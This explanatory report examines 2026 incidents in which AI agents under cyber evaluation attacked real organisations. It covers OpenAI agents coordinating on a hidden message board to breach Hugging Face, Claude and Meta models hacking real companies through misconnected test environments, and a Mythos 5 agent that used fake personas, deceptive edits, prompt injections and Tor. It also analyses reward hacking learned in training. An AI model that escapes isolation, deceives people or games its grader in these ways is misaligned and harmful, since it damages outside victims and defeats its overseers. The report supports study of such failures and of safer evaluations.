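At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that some external process killed them but do not know what it was. The remaining agents went on collecting credentials and code until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. These interruptions make it hard to say how far the attack would otherwise have gone.

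Between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 1,200 agents that joined the board were a small share of the tens of thousands in the experiments. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, though some only briefly. The split between the two models is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was better behaved, because OpenAI withheld some details of the experiments, and the models' rates can't be compared without the number of runs for each.

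### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not know whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

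An alert about a different intrusion led OpenAI to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On July 19, agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Some of them ran on a third unreleased model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training, and they regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left on the package server. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in on its systems.

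OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement, on July 21, that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate about the events of July 19, but OpenAI did not catch the attack on Hugging Face, which had been over for six days. Hugging Face found and stopped that attack without knowing where it came from.

The announcement also described the second model as "pre-release". A week later OpenAI said the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. By then AI executives were publicly asking for more detail, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported, and OpenAI had promised a technical report, which it published on August 26, the same day as the outside investigation.

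OpenAI took longer to shut down the models than to shut down the benchmark. It reported on July 23 that it had stopped all work involving the internal research model's family, but then found one more version still running and stopped that version on July 29.

### The outside investigation

Much of what the public knows about the agents' behavior comes from Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

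The investigators first worked from roughly 285 agent transcripts selected by OpenAI, which a later check suggested covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the final visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some the investigators already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and, for 93 of them, found the exact action that had sent the message. From this they estimate that their final set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

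The investigation was narrow, however. OpenAI agreed to seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13, dates it chose itself. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behavior, whether the agents had attacked unrelated targets, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They also did not examine the July 19 intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Because OpenAI had locked away the internal research model, the investigators could read what the model had done but could not test what it would do under other conditions.

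OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and withheld the size of the agents' budgets and details of how it had trained the internal research model. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, no redaction hid anything important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their substantive claims.

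A bigger problem is that the investigators had to rely on an AI model to read most of the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case it failed to spell out that an agent's action against Hugging Face was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as tests.

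Some findings are less exposed to these problems than others. The message counts come largely from text searches, which others could repeat on the same data. The figure of 700 attackers and the findings about why the agents attacked depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts.

### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the agents were trying to cheat on their tasks, but disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face.

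According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for test solutions. In July it wrote that they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's database. The August technical report gives the same explanation, saying that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers and went to get them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published with the report, also calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. This describes their conduct more harshly but doesn't change OpenAI's explanation of their motive.

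Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. It labeled the reason or reasons that appeared in each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
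| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents therefore had both motives. When limited to one primary motive per agent, the model listed the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30.

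The order of events supports Wijk and colleagues. The agents could already produce the flags by July 9, two days before the attack escalated, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution. An answer key would have been little use to such an agent. It still expected to have to convince a judge, so it needed to know what the judge would check.

Some evidence also supports OpenAI's account. The search for Hugging Face credentials began after one agent came across a restricted dataset there containing another model's attempts at CyberGym, a closely related benchmark. The agents later downloaded private CyberGym files. This looks like a search for answers, although records of earlier attempts might also have shown how a scorer treated them. Wijk and colleagues accept that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they did not have time to check the labels in detail.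 The 60 to 30 split in those labels, which cover agents that all joined in the same hour, is too weak to settle which motive came first.

Understanding the scorer was clearly a major motive, though, and OpenAI leaves it out of its explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. The technical report does mention elsewhere that agents tampered with records to trick the automated grader. The omission matters because the two motives point to different weaknesses in the test. If the agents had wanted only solutions, OpenAI could have removed much of the temptation by making sure no answers were available online. Agents that wanted to understand the scorer would still have had a reason to look. Some agents also hoped, without clear evidence, that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the scorer or to the software they had to attack.

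## What happened in the tests run by Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute?

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. Some transcripts suggested that Claude had reached the internet during tests that should have had no internet access, so Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic published an account on July 30, and within a week OpenAI, AISI and Meta each disclosed further incidents.

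Anthropic's incidents, Meta's and one of OpenAI's happened in test environments from Irregular, which runs hacking tests for several AI developers. These environments were mistakenly connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents internet access on purpose.

### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude might have got online. Six contained a break-in, four of them at the same company. These figures don't give the odds that Claude will attack a third party when it has the chance, because the total may include many runs in which Claude couldn't get online or solved its task without trying to.

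The set-up was much the same in all six runs. Claude had to break into a machine belonging to a made-up company and retrieve a flag. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet. Anthropic blames this on a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew about the connection until the July review. Each agent worked alone. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, these had no message board and did not have to defeat any isolation to reach the internet.

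Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. It took about 1,800 actions against the right target without success. Then it searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name, whose application was online. The agent broke in, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The same mistake occurred in all four runs against the fictional company, so the similarity between the names, which came from Irregular's choice of fictional company, was probably a large part of the cause.

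The damage was worse than Anthropic first reported. In July, it described stolen credentials and access to the database. In September, *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added that in the most aggressive of the four runs, the agent had downloaded every user's email address, collected chat histories and deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 chose a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that the target is likely to install. A document in the fictional company's files told new employees to install a Python package that did not exist. The agent decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait. Anthropic thinks the designers may have intended this kind of solution, but the agent was using the real PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It spent most of the session trying to register an account, and at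 one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed to sign up for email.

PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which leaked its credentials to the agent, and the agent used them to get into the company's live database. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them. This is plausible because the name was new and ordinary programmers had no reason to look for it. The agent was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

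In the last of the three incidents, the environment shut down the target machine mid-run because Irregular's set-up kept it running for only 24 hours. The agent, an internal Anthropic research model, scanned roughly 9,000 other machines while looking for its target. It assumed that some machines near its old target were other competitors' exercises and broke into them, downloading files and leaving a script for remote control. Later it recognized the name of a real company, decided that the company was out of scope, and stopped.

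In July Anthropic was somewhat optimistic about this, because the research model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop after recognizing that its target was real. But when Anthropic later replayed the run many times from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. It might have stopped later, but I don't see the original ending as much of a sign of progress.

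None of the three incidents required advanced hacking. The agents got in through flaws such as weak passwords and services that needed no login. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

### A fourth incident, from January

The July search also missed a case, because Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts and they overlooked a batch from tests with internet access. According to SecurityWeek (2026), Anthropic found the batch in August while compiling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate.

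One incident in the new batch, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving it a network address that another machine was already using. It recognized that it could no longer solve the task and tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's scaffold kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times.

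Between those attempts, the agent kept looking for a target. It found a machine that belonged to an outside party, gained administrator access with a password stored there, collected more credentials and changed the system's settings to make access easier. It also read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the agent used up its token budget. Anthropic considers this case less worrying than the other three, largely because the agent tried to quit. The outside party's machine was still compromised, however, and a working exit might have prevented the whole incident.

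Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity, but it still depended on a model's judgment of what counts as an incident.

The January case also shows that agents in Irregular's environments could reach the internet for about six months before anyone noticed, even though Anthropic had the logs of what they did there.

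Anthropic has also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, attributed them to both the company's operational security and the models' own willingness to cause harm. By September Anthropic had concluded that its first account relied too heavily on what the models had written about their situation. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. This is consistent with partly blaming the models, because isolation can prevent harm without making a model less willing to cause it.

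### The same fault in tests of OpenAI's and Meta's models

Anthropic alerted Irregular on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that one of its models had also attacked a real website. OpenAI (2026) described the incident on August 4 in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* but did not name the model.

The circumstances closely match those of the Opus 4.7 incident. The evaluators told OpenAI's model that it had no internet access, but the connection was open, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. The model got into the real site through what appeared to be a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate it. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data but had not finished its audit.

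OpenAI's model and Opus 4.7 may have attacked the same company, but this is a guess because neither developer has named its victim. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 found suspicious user accounts on the site it broke into, including one with "ctf" in its address. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents created these accounts, but they could also have come from the other runs of Opus 4.7.

Meta's case became public a day after OpenAI's. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reported for The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed that the model had exploited a weakness in a third-party service after a configuration error by Irregular gave it internet access. According to Cyber Daily, Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic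 had disclosed. Irregular added that the model had not escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated.

Developers differ in how much blame they accept. Meta's spokesperson attributed the error to Irregular. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A US senator's letter of August 7 questioned Meta's own safeguards, including how the company decides to reduce a model's protections for a test (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). The senator has a point, because although Irregular supplied the faulty environment, the developers supplied models with their protections off, which gave them good reason to check for themselves that the environment was isolated.

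If Irregular is right that the fault was the same each time, these incidents show one company's mistake affecting several clients, so even several of them don't establish that such mistakes are common in test environments. They are better evidence about the agents, because at least six models from three developers found an open connection and used it to break into systems unrelated to their tasks.

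Other cases have appeared since. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) cites, in its list of related incidents, a September NBC News report that a Google model had gained unauthorized access to three outside systems.

### AISI's test of July 25 to 28

AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents had to take over three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolated it from AISI's other systems but did not restrict its internet access.

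AISI found that agents went out of bounds in 10 of the 122 runs. It counted 19 of these actions, which it calls unsanctioned. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. The count of 19 can be misleading because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

In one run, the agent attempted a supply-chain attack. It searched GitHub, a code-hosting site, for words related to its scenario and found an open-source project that it apparently took to be part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of the run from AISI's technical report.

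After another GitHub user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent then used a second fake account to say it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification. A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it delayed this comment so that the two accounts would not look coordinated.

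The agent emailed the project's maintainers under false names and sent them files through a transfer service to try to get them, or the AI coding tools they used, to run its code. AISI had never seen an agent use this kind of deception against real people.

The agent also wrote prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in ordinary text for an AI assistant to follow. It put them where it expected coding assistants to find them.

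One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials for them to reuse. Agents could produce a lot of such material. In a separate run, Mythos 5 created 145 code repositories, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*.

GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have benefited from this help. OpenAI reports that the model used a GitHub credential that another company's agent had left in public view. It also registered accounts with outside internet services and tried to get around limits on its requests. In its other out-of-bounds action, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet, with attack code on it meant for software inside the range. The setup did not work, and OpenAI knows of no outside system that contacted the server.

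One developer's agent could therefore find what another's had posted on a public website, even though each agent had its own virtual machine. AISI could probably have prevented this by restricting what the agents posted online.

### How AISI found out, and what limited the harm

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* pointed out that this was odd because the agents already had ordinary internet access. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The evaluation team began reading the logs within minutes and soon found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

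The response was fast, but by then the out-of-bounds activity had gone on for up to three days. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring picked up the unusual traffic, and an agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have gone undetected for longer.

People outside AISI also prevented harm. The maintainer refused the malicious change. Another GitHub user was suspicious of the agent's code and ran it in an isolated container. The agent briefly gained full control there and looked for credentials, but found none. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that the outcome in several cases depended on people being careful.

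According to Risky Bulletin's summary of the technical report, Mythos 5 also held back from more extensive hacking at some points. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, even though agents often explore their surroundings during such tests.

AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. They include the disabled safeguards, the decision to give the agents internet access, and the lack of explicit rules about what they must not do online. In its public summary, AISI also mentions the agent's persistence and the difficulty of the task, which faulty prompts made harder in some runs. AISI adds that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and was too slow to reconsider.

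Giving agents internet access and no classifiers made out-of-bounds actions possible but not inevitable, since AISI found none in 112 of the 122 runs. This only partly supports Willison's view that it was entirely unsurprising for agents with these settings to attack real targets. Some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions, so the faulty prompts can't fully explain the behavior either. AISI did not vary these factors one at a time in the July test, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

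AISI's account is unlikely to be a publicity stunt to show off how powerful the models were, though Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected this. AISI does not sell the models, and the account embarrasses AISI more than it flatters the developers. GitHub also confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service, and it helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind.

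### How the cases compare

The Hugging Face attack appears here alongside the later disclosures:

| Case | Internet access | The agent's instructions | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | forbidden, but agents got out through a package server | use only the named flaw | Hugging Face, by July 13; OpenAI recognized its own agents' role on July 20 |
| Anthropic at Irregular | accidental | this is a simulation with no internet access | Anthropic, on July 24, and in August for the January case |
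| OpenAI at Irregular | accidental | there is no internet access | Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29 |
| Meta at Irregular | accidental | – | Meta disclosed the incident on August 5 |
| AISI | intended | attack the range; several named systems are off limits; no rules for using the internet | AISI, on July 28, up to three days after the activity began |

Evaluators could not rely on victims to warn them. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) recounts that even at Hugging Face, which stopped the attack on its systems, the monitoring software failed to alert the on-call staff when it first connected the signals. Anthropic learned of its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that its agents have stayed in bounds just because it has never received a complaint.

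Lemieux and Abouzeid, two researchers at Georgetown University, warn that their collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. It therefore can't show how common such behavior is, or how many similar tests ended without trouble.

The agent that behaved more alarmingly did less harm. Opus 4.7, at Irregular, used simple methods and made no attempt to hide, yet it took data from a real company and deleted an account. The Mythos 5 agent at AISI lied to people for hours and achieved almost nothing. Lemieux and Abouzeid explain such differences with a theory of crime that looks at who controls the offender, who protects the target and who manages the place where they meet. At AISI, the controls on the agent were weak by design, but people protected the target effectively. At Irregular, the isolation of the test environment failed, and the companies the agent reached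 were easy to break into.

### Outside reviews

METR is investigating both sets of incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run that ended on PyPI, so outsiders can check at least that part of its account.

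In November, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI published an investigation of the most serious run and said they were giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. They had worked closely with Anthropic, which built Mythos 5, so METR's review should be a useful check on both organizations. They restarted the task from a summary of the agent's work, with simulated tools instead of the real internet, and gave the same situation to other models. Several of these models also continued the attack, which makes it unlikely that the July incident was specific to Mythos 5. In September, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) had already reported similar behavior by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated tests.

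Irregular began its own investigation in July. OpenAI wrote in August that Irregular was also preparing a white paper on how to contain cyber evaluations and run them securely, and that OpenAI would take part.

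## Do persistence and longer runs lead to more rule-breaking?

The longer OpenAI let its agents work in July 2026, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the unauthorised message board. OpenAI takes this as a sign that persistence, though valuable, can make a model's bad tendencies worse. But running time explains only part of the pattern, because OpenAI also found that training had rewarded probing and cheating before the tests began.

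An agent is persistent if it keeps looking for ways to complete its task after repeated failures. It may do this because it was trained or prompted to, or because a large budget lets it continue. An evaluator can quickly shorten a run or rewrite a prompt, but only the developer can change the training, and a habit learned in training may also appear when customers use the model.

### Where the persistence came from

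In OpenAI's case, both training and budget contributed to the rule-breaking. OpenAI had trained its internal research model to be persistent, and it reports that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. Some agents also had far more reasoning tokens than its public products allow. The original instructions told agents to use only the named flaw, but other agents later encouraged them on the message board. Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have treated those requests as instructions.

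In Anthropic's January incident, a broken exit command kept Claude Opus 4.6 running until its tokens ran out, so the model clearly did not choose to persist. Opus 4.7 is harder to classify because it kept working on the right target for about 1,800 actions before it attacked a real company, yet it often gave up early on ExploitGym. Persistence therefore depends on the task and the set-up as well as the model.

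AISI lists the agent's persistent pursuit of its goal first among the factors behind AISI's own incident, but its public summary doesn't list a prompt urging persistence. AISI does use such prompts in some tests. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, AISI's September follow-up, includes a sample prompt that instructs the agent not to give up if its first approach fails. That prompt comes from a simulated test, so it isn't evidence of the prompts the agents received in July.

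### Longer runs and the message board

OpenAI ran its agents at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons while it works. It found that participation in the message board rose with effort and could also rise with task difficulty.

One possible explanation is that longer runs gave agents more time to stumble on the board. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of finding it in any given hour, and this chance never changes. The probability that it has found the board after t hours is

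1 − 0.98^t.

That is 4% after two hours, 38% after one day and 62% after two days. Agents given two days would look much worse than agents given two hours, even though both groups behaved the same in any single hour. To show that long runs make agents behave worse, OpenAI would need to compare hourly rates among agents that were still working and had not yet found the board.

Task difficulty can mislead in a similar way. An agent with an easy task solves it and stops, so the agents still running after a day are mostly the ones that got stuck. Being stuck makes them use more tokens and gives them more reason to cheat, so the extra tokens may not be what causes the cheating. Comparing agents by the effort level that OpenAI set for them largely avoids this problem, provided each level had a similar mix of tasks. Even then, a higher effort level may make an agent better at finding a hidden channel,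 as well as giving it more time to look.

The timing of events gives stronger evidence that long runs mattered. Wijk and colleagues traced the main message board to an agent that noticed it could create folders on the package server. It first asked other agents for help seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible. Either time limit from the ExploitGym designers' own tests would have ended the run before that message. About nine hours after posting it, the same agent started the search for Hugging Face credentials, having run for at least 16 hours.

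A shorter limit might only have delayed the discovery, since other agents had already set up a smaller board that day. It would also have done less to restrain agents that arrived later, because they only had to find the channel that the first agents had needed a long run to build. Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, newcomers to the board joined the attack very quickly.

Long runs may also change how a model judges its situation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, as AISI's most serious run went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to describe the real project maintainer as simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Having more time to find a channel cannot explain that change. The result comes from one model and one run, so it doesn't show that long runs generally distort a model's judgment.

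Extra time can also let an agent finish an attack it has already decided to make. In AISI's September simulations, runs often ended while GPT-6 Astra was still struggling to open the accounts it needed. The September follow-up therefore reports its attack rates as lower bounds. The model would have completed fewer attacks in shorter runs, but it would have been just as willing to attempt them.

### Urgent and encouraging instructions

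Designers often tell agents that a task is urgent or that they should work around errors, because agents complete more tasks that way. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026) described what agents with such prompts did on a fictional company's network. Irregular built the agents from public models and gave them three office jobs.

In one test, a lead agent asked an analyst agent to find a fact in a restricted report on the company's internal wiki. The analyst was denied access and reported that it could not continue. The lead agent had been instructed "Do not take no for an answer!", so it kept sending the analyst back. In one run, it told the analyst an invented story about a furious board of directors. The analyst eventually found a flaw in the wiki, gave itself administrator access and fetched the report.

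Another agent managed a backup server. Its prompt described downloads as urgent and included an instruction not to accept errors. When antivirus software blocked a file, the agent found an administrator password in an unrelated script and used it to turn the software off. In the third test, two agents were writing a social media post that had to include a password, but a filter blocked it. They tried disguising the password in several ways and, in rare cases, hid it in invisible characters.

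Irregular argues that agents can read motivational wording as permission to attack. The backup agent's transcript fits this account, because the agent cited the urgency of the task when it decided to bypass the antivirus software. But Irregular does not compare the same tasks with and without the urgent wording, so the experiments can't show how much the wording contributed. Irregular also does not name the models or give success rates. In the backup and social media tests, the agents usually refused or stopped, so the attacks Irregular describes were not typical.

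Other parts of the design also encouraged an attack. Irregular left a password where the backup agent could find it, and the wiki's error page mentioned security flaws. In two of the three tests, the user was malicious, asking for malware in one and for the publication of a password in the other. The wiki test is the best evidence about ordinary work because its user asked an innocent question, but its lead agent had instructions to make its analysts "creatively work around any obstacles", which comes close to ordering the attack.

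AISI's September follow-up did vary the wording, but by adding a limit rather than encouragement. The agents began simulated hacking tasks with a summary of many failed attempts. In some runs, the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. GPT-6 Astra reached the most severe stage of an attack in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and 4 of 49 with it.

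The fall from 52% to 8% is too large to be due to chance. The researchers chose the ten scenarios because they most often led Astra out of bounds, so the same sentence might make less difference elsewhere. They changed nothing else in the prompt, which shows that a clear limit can prevent most attacks without removing any encouragement. To measure the effect of encouragement, an evaluator would have to run the same tasks with and without the lines about not giving up.

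The scaffold can also prompt an agent to continue without anyone intending it. When an agent in these simulations asked a question, software sent a stock reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. AISI describes this as a standard feature of the tools it uses for agent tests. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, and in 44% it treated the stock reply as permission, sometimes after noting that the reply was automatic.

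This problem also depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, so the stock reply can't have misled them in this way. When a model does ask, the reply can serve as approval for an attack, even though it was meant only to keep a stalled run moving.

### What training had already rewarded

The rival explanation is that the models had learned to probe and cheat before any evaluation began, and long runs merely gave them the opportunity. Much of a model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score. This training makes behavior that earned a high score more likely, even if that behavior was cheating.

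OpenAI found examples of this in its own training records. One agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its outputs with those of a hidden copy. It found a way into the environment that held the copy and submitted the original program as its own work. Another agent had to set a particular update time for a post on a practice website, but the site had no control for this. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. Training rewarded both agents.

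OpenAI then searched the reasoning and actions it had recorded during training to see how often such behavior occurred. The searches covered training runs that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack:

| Behavior | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | rose |
| Probing infrastructure outside the task | rose |
| All unauthorised communication between agents | roughly constant |
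| More serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data | rose sharply |

Most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, so its rise is less alarming than it may look. The increase in probing is closer to what happened in July. OpenAI says probing was particularly common when the agent's expected tools or internet access were missing or broken.

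OpenAI trained the research model while agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to the internet, which links the training more directly to the July attack. OpenAI erased the board in early July, but that would not have undone anything the model had already learned. When the agents built a new board two days later, they may have been adapting a method they already knew rather than inventing one under pressure. OpenAI thinks earlier training with an official collaboration tool had also taught its models that working with other agents is worthwhile.

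This is good evidence that the behavior came before the evaluation, but weaker evidence that the rewards caused it. OpenAI searched for these behaviors after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Models also become more capable during training, so some of the increase may come from the model getting better at finding flaws. The most convincing test would be to repeat the training without rewarding the cheats, then run the resulting model on the same evaluation.

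*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research, came closer to isolating the effect of training. The researchers took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then taught each copy that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Copies from later in the run more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader rewarded.

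That fits the behavior of the agents at OpenAI, which spent days trying to satisfy a judge that was not there. But o3 is an older model, and the study tested whose wishes a model follows, not whether it will break into a company's servers. The study shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to follow its grader's wishes, but it does not show that this caused the July attack.

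Comparing different models on the same tasks also points to training. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting from a record of failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
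| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

A difficult task and a history of failure did not lead every model to attack. The differences between models may not all reflect willingness to attack. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, while newer Anthropic models more often suspected that the exercise was testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 behaved as it did because its training favored finishing the task, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained it.

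The two explanations are compatible. Training affects how likely an agent is to take a forbidden route when it finds one, and a longer run lets it find more of them. Cutting the budget would make a test safer, but the model would still have the tendency when someone later gave it a long task.

### Many agents at once

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in parallel. As with repeated attempts, this made behavior that was unlikely for any one agent likely to occur in at least one of them. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents finds one is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%.

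If the agents had stayed isolated, two bad runs would be expected, but the message board let the rest benefit from what a few had found. On July 11, participation in the Hugging Face attack rose from about 20% of the agents active on the board to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way to read files from the company's servers. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined because they expected the attack to help the group's cheating research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

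The board also weakened the limits on individual runs, because when a token limit stopped one agent, another could carry on from the same point. The agent that started the board had less budget left than a newcomer with the same task, so it passed on its notes and let the newcomer take over. The newcomer became a leading coordinator. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work from the newcomer, directly or through other agents.

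A small remaining budget could make an agent more willing to take risks, so more tokens don't necessarily mean worse conduct. When coordinators needed volunteers for risky experiments, they looked for agents with little budget left, since those agents had less to lose. One agent that had promised to take part tried to delay, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the results might help hundreds of others.

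Many of the agents had found the board while already looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a random sample. The high rate of participation in the attack therefore does not show that the board led agents to misbehave when they otherwise would not have. An evaluator could measure the board's influence by running a simulated test in which a random half of the agents see such a board, then comparing how often each half cheats.

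Serious misconduct does not require parallel runs, however. The Claude agents that broke into real companies in Irregular's environments each worked alone.

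## What do agents do when a task cannot be solved as set?

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that cheated in OpenAI's July tests usually had an impossible task. The agents had to attack existing software, so one that got stuck often thought of downloading another version of the program or looking for instructions online. Either idea led it to the package server, where it could come across the message board.

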